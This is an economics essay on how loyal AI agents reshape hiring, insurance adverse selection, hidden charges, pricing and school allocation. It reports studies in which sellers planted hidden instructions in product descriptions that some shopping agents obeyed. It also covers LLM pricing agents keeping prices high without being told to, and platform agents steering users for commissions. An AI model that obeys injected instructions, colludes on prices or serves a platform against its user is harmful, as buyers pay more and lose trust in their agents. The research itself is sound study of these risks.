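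Their analysis of nearly 1,500 scripts from machine-learning competitions fits this distinction. Stronger contestants used about as many mechanistic techniques as weaker ones and considerably more creative ones. But those competitions took place before ChatGPT, and AI can now do much of what then counted as creative, so an employer would have to keep making the test harder. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill suggests that too many people can get close to the maximum score on many tests, and that a test with room for higher scores might let talented people use AI to pull further ahead.

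Employers could also check whether applicants understand what they submit. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models academic hiring in which recruiters consider both an applicant's list of papers and a test of understanding. Recruiters reject an applicant who has a long list but fails the test, because only someone who doesn't understand the work can fail. In some of the model's equilibria, a recruiter would reject an applicant with an extraordinary number of papers even without a failed test, because only someone who had relied on AI instead of studying could have produced so many. In those equilibria, an agent that made its client's record as impressive as possible would harm the client.

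AI can make interviews cheaper too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that assigned 53,660 applications to either AI or human interviewers. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work, and more of them staying for at least a short time. The last result suggests that the extra hires were not simply weaker candidates.

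An applicant's choice of interviewer can become a signal. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a study by Jabarian and Reshidi of 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. The researchers randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and some to an AI, and let the rest choose. In a model they built from the data, if firms ignore the choice, applicants gain by picking the interviewer that makes them look best, and firms lose. If firms take the choice into account and applicants know this, firms and strong applicants gain slightly, but weak applicants do worse than under random assignment. A loyal agent that advised every client to choose as strong applicants do would presumably weaken this signal.

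### Who loses when records count for more

Most of these tests take time or money, and the easiest substitute for a letter is a record that already exists. On Freelancer.com, a reputation score one standard deviation better was worth about as much as a price $28 lower before ChatGPT, and $46 lower by 2024. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible facts explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals used to reveal. The simulated losses therefore fell mainly on able people within every visible group, rather than on particular countries or levels of experience.

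Even so, people without a record have the fewest other ways to show what they can do. Freelancer.com displays past customers' reviews beside every application, but Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have nothing comparable. An employer who can learn nothing from their letters may rely on a well-known university or a recommendation from someone it trusts, which favours people who already have money and contacts. Some people do gain from the change, such as capable engineers who were at a disadvantage when letters mattered because they wrote badly or never had the time to tailor twenty letters.

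Suppose an established freelancer's good reviews show that she is worth $150 to an employer. Newcomers are equally likely to be worth $200 or nothing, so an employer expects a newcomer to be worth $100. When cover letters reflected ability, an able newcomer could use one to show that she was worth $200 and get the job. Now that they don't, she loses to the established freelancer, and without a first job she can't get the reviews that would help her win a second.

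Qian and Yu describe a related model by Ashlagi and colleagues, in which a fairly low-effort assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give inexperienced applicants a chance again.

An employer will pay for such an assessment only if it costs less than the employer expects to gain. In the example, testing a newcomer has a 50% chance of finding someone worth $50 more than the established freelancer, so a test is worth $25 to the employer. The employer will pay $20 for it but not $30, even if passing would start a newcomer's career and give every later employer a useful review. Because the employer pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit, employers will probably test too few newcomers without help from the platform or somebody else.

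## Private information and markets that shrink or collapse

Employers who can no longer tell applicants apart still fill their jobs, but in other markets hidden information can stop trade altogether, because the people with the best goods or the lowest risks leave first. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains this with used cars. In his model, with dollar figures added, owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, with all values equally likely, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Ideally, every car would be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their car at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $1,000. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then won't sell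 either, and the rest are worth on average only three quarters of the new price to buyers, so no cars are sold at any price.

This happens because owners know more than buyers. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value an unknown car at $1,000 on average and buyers would value it at $1,500, so every car would sell.

Insurers have the same problem with customers. A single price tends to attract the people who, for reasons only they know, cost the most to serve, which is called adverse selection. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance. When an insurer raised its price, healthier applicants dropped out, and those who remained cost even more to insure on average. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65, though lower incomes may explain part of that gap. Akerlof found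 a similar obstacle in Indian credit markets. City banks charged 6% to 10% interest while village moneylenders charged up to 50%, but an outsider who tried to undercut the moneylenders would mostly have attracted borrowers the moneylenders knew to avoid.

### Three clients who learn their own risks

Three people want health insurance for next year. Their treatment will cost $200, $400 and $600 on average, but nobody knows which person has which cost. Each would pay $50 more than their expected cost to avoid the risk of a large bill. Everyone's expected cost is $400, so competing insurers charge $400, all three people buy, and total surplus is $150.

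Now each client gets a loyal agent that can predict the client's cost from medical records and watch data, which the insurers can't do. The first client's cover is worth only $250 to her, so her agent advises her not to pay $400. The other two cost an average of $500, so the price rises to that. The second client would pay at most $450, so he leaves too. The third pays $600 for cover worth $650. Total surplus has fallen to $50, and two people are uninsured even though each would have paid more than their cover costs.

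Each agent advised its client correctly. While the price is still $400, a prediction raises a client's average gain from $50 to $100, because the client can buy insurance only when it is worth the price. Once all three clients have predictions, the average gain falls to about $17. This step-by-step collapse is called unraveling. The first client's departure raised the average cost of insuring those who remained, and no price made her take that into account.

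If insurers can make the same predictions, they can offer each client an individual price.

| Who can predict costs | Prices paid | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $400, $400, $400 | $150 |
| Only the clients' agents | $600, with two people uninsured | $50 |
| Agents and insurers | $200, $400, $600 | $150 |

The first and last rows have the same surplus, but most people who didn't yet know their own risk would prefer the first, where they would pay $400 for certain. With public predictions, they face an equal chance of paying $200, $400 or $600, and once the prediction exists, nobody can insure them against turning out to be a high risk.

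Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considers people who own claims to corn that pay out only in certain conditions. If everyone learns before trading which conditions will occur, some claims become worthless and their owners can no longer share the risk. He concludes that such people "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the news.

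Hirshleifer makes two qualifications that matter for health. First, news is useful when people can act on it, for example by planting differently. Similarly, a client who learns early about a risk of heart disease may be able to prevent the disease. Second, the news does much less harm if people have already bought insurance.

### When silence counts as bad news

Insurers can learn everyone's predicted risk without making predictions or demanding them. Suppose three clients have agents that can prove what they know, perhaps with a certified test. The first client's agent reveals her low risk and gets her a price of $200. The two who stay silent cost $500 on average, so the second client's agent reveals his risk too and gets him a price of $400. Insurers can then work out that the third client costs $600. All three buy insurance, but none has kept their medical risk private. Whether the market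 shrinks or privacy disappears therefore depends largely on whether agents can prove their predictions.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that this can happen even with a single seller. If a seller who cannot lie says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said seven. Rational buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what he tells them, so he does best by telling them everything. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

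*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applies the argument to personal data. One American insurer offered drivers up to 25% off if they let a device in the car record how they drove. Good drivers had a reason to accept, and Peppet expects insurers to eventually treat refusal as an admission of bad driving. Giving people control over their data doesn't prevent this, because they choose to share it. In the example, if the first client withholds her medical records because she dislikes sharing them, insurers will charge her $600. She would pay only $250, so she goes without insurance even though she is the healthiest of the three.

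In practice, disclosure often stops short of this. Peppet cites a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that did not require SAT scores, in which the best scorers disclosed their results but some in the middle did not. Before US law required nutrition labels on salad dressings, low-fat brands used them and fattier ones didn't, perhaps because shoppers couldn't tell how bad an unlabelled dressing might be. Insurers are likely to draw harsher conclusions from missing information than shoppers do.

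Disclosure costs can also prevent full unraveling, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that small ones need not. Full disclosure remains a possible equilibrium unless disclosing costs some people so much that they would do better to let others assume the worst. Agents that collect and send records almost for free would make such cases rarer. They would also remove a common excuse for silence, since it is hard to believe that customers don't know their own risk once everyone has an agent that can predict it.

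### How far real markets unravel

Insurers often refuse to cover people at any price. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) reports that the four largest US health insurers rejected one in seven individual applications between 2007 and 2009. Hendren tests whether applicants' private knowledge could explain why insurers rejected them instead of charging them more.

He first works out when an insurer can sell nothing. Let p be a person's privately known chance of a loss l, w their wealth, and u′ the value to them of an extra dollar. Let m be the average risk of everyone in the group whose risk is at least p. No policy, or menu of policies, can be profitable if this holds for everyone whose loss is possible but not certain:

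u′(w − l)/u′(w) ≤ [m/(1 − m)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

The left side is the most the person would pay for a small amount of cover, as a multiple of their own fair price. The right side is the multiple an insurer would have to charge to cover this person together with everyone at higher risk. Hendren calls the part of that multiple above 1 an implicit tax. The first of the three clients has a cost of $200 and faces a price of $400, so in simple dollar terms she would have to pay a tax of 100%, but she is willing to pay only 25%.

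Hendren then used a survey that asked older Americans how likely they thought certain losses were, such as entering a nursing home, and compared their answers with what happened. Among people insurers would reject, the answers helped predict losses even after he allowed for what insurers could observe. For a market to exist, these people would have to accept implicit taxes of about 82% for long-term care insurance, 66% for disability insurance and 42% for life insurance. Among people insurers accept, he found no statistically significant evidence of private information.

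This suggests that insurance markets can look healthy because insurers reject the groups in which unraveling would occur. AI agents might spread the problem to the groups insurers now accept. Hendren gives the example of a woman who has had a stroke and knows whether her children would look after her at home. An agent that handles a healthy client's family messages and medical records might give that client a similar advantage over insurers.

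Genetic tests provide the closest evidence on what better private predictions would do. In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024) study critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a serious disease such as cancer. They use genetic and health data on nearly 500,000 people in Britain. They assume that buyers know their genetic risk scores, which add up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants, but that insurers are not allowed to use the scores.

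About 5% of men whom insurers would treat as average risks for prostate cancer can expect to develop it by age 65. On a cautious estimate of how accurate future risk scores will be, men near the bottom of the range would know their risk was 0.4% and men near the top would know theirs was 16.5%, but insurers would charge them all the same price.

For policies covering several diseases, today's scores imply taxes of 31% for men and 27% for women, while future scores would imply taxes of 54% to 244% for men and 46% to 146% for women. For comparison, Hendren's methods gave taxes of 7% to 35% for functioning markets and 43% to 83% for markets that had collapsed. In a simple model of the market for a heart-condition policy, the share of people who buy falls from 30% to 21.4% with today's scores and to zero with future scores.

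These are forecasts, and the real market is still growing, probably because few people have had such tests. If only 10% of people knew their scores, there would be little adverse selection even with future technology. But people seem to act on what they learn. Azevedo and colleagues cite a study in which carriers of the gene variant for Huntington's disease were five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance. Agents could increase adverse selection by encouraging more clients to take tests and explaining what the results mean for their insurance.

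Insurers' own AI may reduce adverse selection by narrowing the gap between what insurers and their customers know about risk. According to *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), models trained on images and maps should help more insurers tell risks apart, though the effect depends on what data they may use, what rivals offer and how readily customers switch. But in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), prices from XGBoost, a machine-learning method, tended to attract riskier customers than prices from simpler models did, even though XGBoost predicted costs more accurately. That result comes from comparing prices on two datasets, without observing real customers switch.

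There seems to be no direct evidence yet on what happens when AI agents choose insurance for their clients. The nearest experiments concern trade. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), ten leading models traded for their own gain in simulated markets. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, gains fell when every agent was told everyone's exact values instead of only how those values ranked. They dropped from 95% of the maximum to 64% with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% with Grok 4.7, because the agents held out for better prices and missed good trades. But in a game where agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact values raised the gains with Claude Sonnet 5 from 72% to 86%. So sharing all the information does not guarantee that agents will make every worthwhile deal, though these agents knew their own values from the start and had no risks to insure.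 *Verification Required* (2026) introduces a test environment in which AI agents make claims that others can check at a cost, which could be useful for studying unraveling by disclosure.

### What the remedies ask of a loyal agent

A law could require all three clients to buy at $400. Total surplus would return to $150, and nobody would pay more for being a high risk. Akerlof makes a similar argument for Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. He says it is quite possible that everyone would be willing to pay the expected cost of their own cover, but that no private insurer could afford to sell it.

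Under a mandate, a loyal agent only has to obey the law, but the first client now pays $400 for cover worth $250 to her. All three clients would have welcomed the mandate before they knew their risks. Once they know them, the first client's agent should look for an exemption or the smallest policy allowed, so the law must also set how much cover people buy.

Mandates are harder to justify where cautious people buy more insurance and also have fewer accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a mandate may then just transfer money from cautious people to overconfident ones. Accurate agents would probably make this pattern less common by telling cautious clients when they are overpaying.

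Limits on data can backfire, even though they seem kinder to people at high risk. Peppet compares three kinds of rule. Forbidding insurers to ask for information does little, because low-risk people will volunteer it. Forbidding people to disclose it is hard to enforce and restricts their speech. He thinks forbidding insurers to use the information works best against unraveling by disclosure. The United States has done this for genetic information in health insurance.

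Such a ban protects privacy but leaves clients free to act on their own predictions. In the example, it moves the market from the last row of the table to the middle one. The third client pays $600 either way, and the other two lose their insurance, so the ban helps nobody. Azevedo and colleagues likewise conclude that simple bans sometimes leave some people worse off than an alternative would, and nobody better off. Bans can also interact badly. In the theoretical model in Holzapfel's *Classification risk in health insurance* (2023), banning the use of behavioural data worsens adverse selection on genetic differences.

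Lawmakers could instead forbid agents to make the predictions, but then an agent might be unable to give its own client a life-saving warning. A better compromise is to let insurers use some genetic information for very large policies, as countries such as Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden do. This limits how much cover people can buy based on information the insurer lacks. A loyal agent might split a large policy among several insurers to avoid the rule, so the limit should apply to a person's total cover.

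Long-term contracts could preserve the pooled price if people signed them before they knew their risks. A loyal agent should then advise its client to sign first and look at the prediction later. But the first client will want to leave once she learns she is healthy, and only an exit fee of at least $150 would keep her. Many critical illness policies fix the premium in advance, which protects buyers whose health gets worse, but this does not stop healthy buyers from cancelling. Signing early enough is also difficult, since genes are fixed at conception and an agent may have been watching its client's health for years.

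Employers can pool risks by insuring all their workers together, whatever each worker's agent predicts. This requires no restraint from the agents unless workers can opt out. But Akerlof points out that people usually need to be fairly healthy to have a job, so group insurance is least available to those who need it most.

Warranties are the easiest remedy to reconcile with loyalty, at least for goods. If a good used car has a 10% chance of needing a $1,000 repair and a bad one has a 50% chance, a promise to pay for the repair costs the good car's owner $100 on average and the bad car's owner $500. Buyers don't need to know which car they are getting, and the good car's owner gains by making the promise. Grossman shows that if sellers can offer a full warranty, rational buyers will take anything less as a sign of poor quality. A warranty protects buyers only to the extent that the seller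 can pay, and it gives them less reason to look after the car.

Insurance customers can't offer a similar warranty, because a customer who guaranteed her own health would keep the risk she wanted to insure against. She can show some confidence in her health by accepting a large deductible, the part of each claim that customers pay themselves. But when private information is as severe as in Hendren's condition, no combination of premiums and deductibles will restore the market.

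## Sellers' agents that exploit buyers, and buyers' agents as a defence

Insurance markets shrink when buyers know more than sellers. In most consumer markets the sellers know more, partly because they decide what buyers see, so an agent loyal to the buyer narrows the gap instead of widening it. The argument for loyalty is strongest in these markets, because many firms profit from their customers' mistakes and competition often fails to stop them.

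### A cheap room with hidden charges

Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, ask why firms hide charges that they could easily publish. In one survey they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink may cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. If all buyers were rational, hiding a charge would be pointless because they would assume it was as high as it could be, as in Grossman's example of the apples. Hiding a charge can be profitable when enough buyers never think about it.

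Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and hotels also add $40 in hidden charges for extras that cost them nothing. Half the guests are naive, so they compare only room prices and pay the $40. The other half are wary and avoid the charges by planning ahead, which takes $10 worth of effort. Hotels collect an average of $20 per guest in charges, so competition pushes the room price down to $80. The total cost is $90 for a wary guest, including the effort, and $120 for a naive one. The hotel loses $20 on each wary guest and makes $20 on each naive guest.

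Now suppose one hotel drops its charges, sets its room price at $100 and warns everybody about its rivals' charges. The warning makes naive guests wary, but a wary guest can avoid the charges and stay at a rival for $90, so has no reason to pay the honest hotel $100. The warning costs the rivals money and brings the honest hotel no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it applies even when advertising is free.

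A loyal agent can protect its client without having to win customers for a hotel. Suppose agents can avoid the charges with almost no effort.

| | Room price | Cost to guests who avoid the charges | Cost to naive guests | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No agents, half the guests naive** | $80 | $90 | $120 | $105 |
| **Agents for three quarters, the rest naive** | $90 | $90 | $130 | $100 |
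| **Agents for everyone** | $100 | $100 | – | $100 |

When everyone has an agent, nobody wastes effort on avoiding charges and the average guest saves $5. The formerly naive guests gain $20 each, while the formerly wary ones lose $10 because nobody subsidises their rooms any more. Guests as a group remain better off when all of them have agents, unlike in a contest, where the advantage of a better agent disappears once the other side has one too.

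The average cost is the same in the middle row, but the guests without agents pay $30 more than their rooms cost to supply, and $10 more than they paid before the other guests got agents. That $10 is a pecuniary externality, so it does not make the outcome inefficient, but it makes Goodin's condition that everyone should have a representative very important.

Agents may also remove a limit on the charges. If avoiding the charges takes $10 worth of effort, a hotel can cut them to $10 and collect that from everybody, because wary guests will no longer bother to avoid them. Once fewer than a quarter of guests are naive, this earns more than collecting $40 from naive guests alone. But if agents can avoid any charge without effort, hotels have no reason to lower their charges however few naive guests remain, and the last few pay almost $140.

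The guests who need an agent most are the least likely to buy one. A wary guest would pay up to $10 for an agent that saved her the effort. A naive guest could save $40 but doesn't know there is anything to save. Naive guests may therefore get an agent only if it comes free with something else, such as a phone.

### Personal prices and pitches

Sellers can use AI to estimate what each customer would pay. Suppose headphones cost $40 to make, and three customers would pay up to $60, $100 and $150. If the seller must charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is $100. Two customers buy, the seller makes a $120 profit, and the customer willing to pay $150 gains $50. If the seller can charge each customer the most they would pay, all three buy and the seller makes a $190 profit. Total surplus rises from $170 to $190, but the customers gain nothing.

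Shahidi and colleagues expect personalised prices to have both kinds of effect, and consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices. In the example, the customers do best if their agents reveal only some information. If the first customer's agent can prove that she won't pay more than $60, perhaps with a student card, the seller will sell to her at that price and keep charging the other two $100 each. Total surplus is again $190, and this time the keenest customer keeps her $50, provided her agent doesn't tell the seller how much she wants the headphones.

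AI can also personalise persuasion. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) point out in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that targeted advertising currently relies on statistical guesses about large groups and has little effect on most individuals. They expect a company to manipulate a user much more effectively if its agent knows that user as well as a close friend would. The user's own agent could read the sales pitch in the user's place and pass on only the facts. Shahidi and colleagues think such agents would be hard to sway with exaggerated advertising, though that depends on how well the agents resist manipulation.

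### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also keep prices high by responding to each other's prices. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $20, for $30. Each day 100 people buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal, so each shop earns $500 a day. If one cuts its price to $29, it earns $900 that day, but if the other matches the cut the next morning, each then earns only $450 a day. After eight days of matched prices, the first shop has lost the $400 it gained. An agent that looks further ahead than this will leave the price at $30. The two agents can therefore keep the price high without any agreement, while each serves its client faithfully.

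Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer studied whether pricing agents built on language models would behave like this without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their experiments as the first to claim to test this. The agents kept prices above the competitive level in markets where the sellers' products differed somewhat.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. In 25 of 28 pairings of conventional learning algorithms, prices were at the competitive level after ten million rounds. But language-model agents set up as in the earlier study, which chose a new price every round after reading the raw history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. Other language-model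 agents saw a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices to draw from over the next 25 rounds. When these agents faced each other, prices moved toward the competitive level. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the most important factors, which are the information the agent receives and how it sets prices.

This result counts against buyers' agents as a defence, because comparing prices doesn't help when every seller charges too much. Customers who always find the cheapest seller already behave like people with perfect shopping agents, and prices still stayed high.

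Buyers' agents could do more by pooling orders. Suppose a coordinator combines a month's demand for 3,000 kettles into one order. Each shop can expect to earn $15,000 from it if both charge $30, but a shop that charges $29 wins the whole order and earns $27,000. If the other shop then matches the price, each loses $1,500 on every later order, so it takes eight months instead of eight days for the losses to cancel the $12,000 gain. Many sellers' agents would then be inclined to cut the price, particularly if they expected the other shop to do the same.

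Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the problem also occurs in real markets. A study cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that margins rose at stations with a single local rival when both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had merely predicted demand better, we would expect a station to gain even if its rival didn't adopt it. But most of the research concerns markets with two sellers, and high prices are harder to sustain with more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that differences in patience make coordination harder. In the kettle example, an agent that maximises only this week's profit will cut its price today.

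### How well shopping agents choose

A buyer's agent can help only if it chooses well and sellers can't easily fool it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and live music, and a purchase that lacked any of them was worthless to that customer.

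When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, strong models such as GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible result. The leading models did less well when they had to search for businesses themselves, but they still beat a strategy of picking the cheapest business that had the right items and ignoring amenities.

When searches returned 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They also tended to accept the first offer they received. Even GPT-4.1, which did so least, accepted the first offer from a contractor 60% of the time and the third only 13% of the time. This tendency gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones, so a business in such a market might gain more from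 responding faster than from improving what it sells.

Some businesses in the experiments also tried to manipulate customers' agents by inventing awards or satisfied customers, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding instructions to the agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of this. According to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary of its own study, GPT-4o and two small open models sent every payment to the business that used hidden instructions. Microsoft concludes that agents should assist people's decisions instead of replacing them. That would prevent some bad purchases, but a person who approves the agent's choice may never see the better offer it ignored.

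Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had agents choose a product from a page of eight, arranged in two rows of four, and randomly varied the prices, ratings and positions. All three main models preferred the top row. By the paper's estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it, GPT-4.1 about 2.8 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1.4 times. Their preferred columns differed. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and similar biases appeared when agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

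Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models are much stronger. Allouah and colleagues found that some errors were shrinking in newer models. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%, whereas the newer GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper products only about 9% of the time. But position bias remained in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where an update switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top.

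Better models will probably stop missing the cheapest item, because that is plainly a mistake. A habit of picking the top row when products are equally good may last longer, since it costs the client nothing in any single purchase. But if millions of agents share the habit, a platform can charge sellers for the top row, and sellers may pass that cost on to customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, separately learned strategies that together exploited shopping agents' biases.

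Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to buyers' agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent revise a product's description using competitors' sales data. A single revision significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. With eight products, an equal share would be 12.5%. Buyers also benefit if the new description tells them something useful. But if every seller learns which phrases make a model more likely to choose a product, most of the gains in market share will cancel out.

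### Agents that work for the platform

Loyal agents can make all of these errors, but a platform's agent may also choose badly on purpose. Suppose every hotel guest uses an agent supplied by a booking platform. The agent lets guests pay the $40 in hidden charges, and the hotel gives the platform $15 of that. Hotels keep the other $25, so competition brings the room price down to $75, and every guest pays $115 including the charges. With loyal agents, they would all pay $100. The average guest did better even with no agent, at $105, because half the guests were wary enough to avoid the charges themselves.

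*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), gives Amazon as an example of such a conflict of interest. In 2025 the company introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that can buy products from other shops' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it became part of "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on a customer's shopping history and preferences. Amazon has reasons to favour its own products and those of its advertisers, and it doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs them against alternatives. The brief shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but not that it does so.

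Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure would be enough, because customers may never see the options their agent rejected and may have no better agent to switch to. They want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, at first in sectors such as health care and finance. The software itself could not bear the duty, since it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The companies would have to:

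- disclose commissions and other commercial ties that could influence the agent;
- stop agents from steering users toward the company's products or partners in ways that materially harm the users;
- use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Enforcement would be difficult, because the hotel guest in the example probably never learns of the $15 commission and wouldn't sue over it if she did. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think private lawsuits are not enough. In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft under which providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission. It would forbid agents to benefit their providers to the detriment of users.

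Kapoor and colleagues would rather give users control of the agent. Their "agent advocates" would run on a user's own device or in a private cloud and act only for that user. They worry that a platform's agent will be very hard to leave after it has spent years learning someone's habits. An advocate could carry that knowledge from one shop to another and combine several platforms' services, so users wouldn't have to stay within any one of them. This would require good open models, affordable computing power, common technical standards and rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. Access is already in dispute. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, after allegations that it had accessed the site without permission.

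Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient and works well, that companies selling advocates will face the same temptations as platforms, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. They reply that it is worth moving as far toward user control as is feasible, even if platforms' agents never disappear. That seems right for ordinary shopping.

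But Kapoor and colleagues also call advocates a "pareto improvement" over the path toward platform agents. That goes too far, because platforms would lose money and some users might too. Kapoor and colleagues admit that advocates do not address collective action problems, and the earlier cases suggest that advocates can make these problems worse. A platform that serves many users at once can sometimes coordinate them, as Google Maps did for its drivers.

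### Hiding prices from agents

Sceptics can reply that sellers will find ways to confuse agents too, as Shahidi and colleagues warn. Gabaix and Laibson think hidden charges have a life cycle, in which customers gradually learn to avoid one charge while firms invent others.

Agents could make that cycle much less profitable, because they can learn from one another's clients. Suppose a hotel chain spends $10,000 devising a new $40 charge. If 10,000 guests each discover the charge only by paying it, the chain collects $400,000. If the agents' supplier spots the charge after 100 guests have paid it and warns all its agents, the chain collects $4,000 and loses $6,000 overall.

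Agents can also assume that a seller who won't guarantee a total price will add charges. If a hotel advertises a room for $80 but won't guarantee the final bill, an agent can assume $40 in unavoidable charges and compare the room at $120. A hotel that guarantees a total of $100 then wins the booking. The honest hotel failed earlier because wary guests could book its rivals' subsidised rooms and avoid the extra charges. Guests can't get that subsidy when the charges are unavoidable, so hiding the price only drives careful agents away.

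Sellers would do better to exploit what buyers' agents find difficult. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that a hotel could have confused many 2025 models by listing a hundred nearly identical room types, or by sending a mediocre offer quickly. Stronger models should resist these tricks better, but sellers will have stronger models too. A law requiring sellers to publish one total price in a standard format would save both sides much of the effort of devising and resisting such tricks.

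Sellers may also try to tell agents from people. In the hotel example, this could help naive guests. If hotels knew who was naive, they would compete for those guests by lowering their room price to $60, and naive guests would pay $100 in total with the charges, like everyone else. A loyal agent would then want to look like a naive guest, book the $60 room and avoid the charges, which would bring back the subsidy at naive guests' expense. It might not have to lie, because an agent using its client's login currently looks just like the client, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note. They propose digital identifiers that would let sellers recognise agents. These would protect people without agents if hotels compete strongly, but with little competition hotels could use them to work out whom to overcharge.

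## School places, bookings and other goods allocated by rules instead of prices

State schools don't sell places, most universities don't sell seats on popular courses, and most restaurants don't sell reservations. They use rules to decide who gets them, so a loyal agent helps its client by making the most of those rules. Under some rules, an agent can do this only by finding out what its client wants and reporting it. Other rules reward false reports or speed, and then other people lose much of what an agent gains for its client.

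### Two ways to fill three schools

Many cities ask each family to rank schools. Each school also has a priority order of students, usually based on things like where a family lives and whether a sibling already attends, with a lottery number to break ties.

The Boston procedure, also called immediate acceptance, has these steps:

1. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school accepts applicants in order of priority until it is full, and these acceptances are final.
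2. Each rejected student applies to the second school on their list, and schools with places left fill them in the same way.
3. The rounds continue down the lists until everyone has a place.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, differs only in that acceptances are provisional. If a student with higher priority applies to a full school in a later round, the school takes that student and rejects one it was holding. The rejected student then applies to the next school on their list. Places become final when a round produces no rejections.

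Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Students A and B both rank them X, Y, Z, and student C ranks them Y, X, Z. A has the highest priority at X, and B has priority over C at Y.

| | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston, honest lists** | X | Z | Y |
| **Boston, B lists Y first** | X | Y | Z |
| **Deferred acceptance, honest lists** | X | Y | Z |

Under the Boston mechanism with honest lists, B loses X to A in the first round, and C already has Y by the second, leaving B with Z. If B's agent lists Y first instead, B beats C to Y and C ends up at Z. The false list wastes nothing by itself, since both assignments are Pareto efficient for the students, but it moves the worst place from B to C. B's agent has lied if the form is meant to record the family's true preferences, but not if it only sets the order in which the schools are considered.

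A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students. B loses nothing by applying to X first, because B can still apply to Y afterwards with the same priority. Under the Boston mechanism, a student rejected by their first choice can lose their second choice too.

### When every list is strategic

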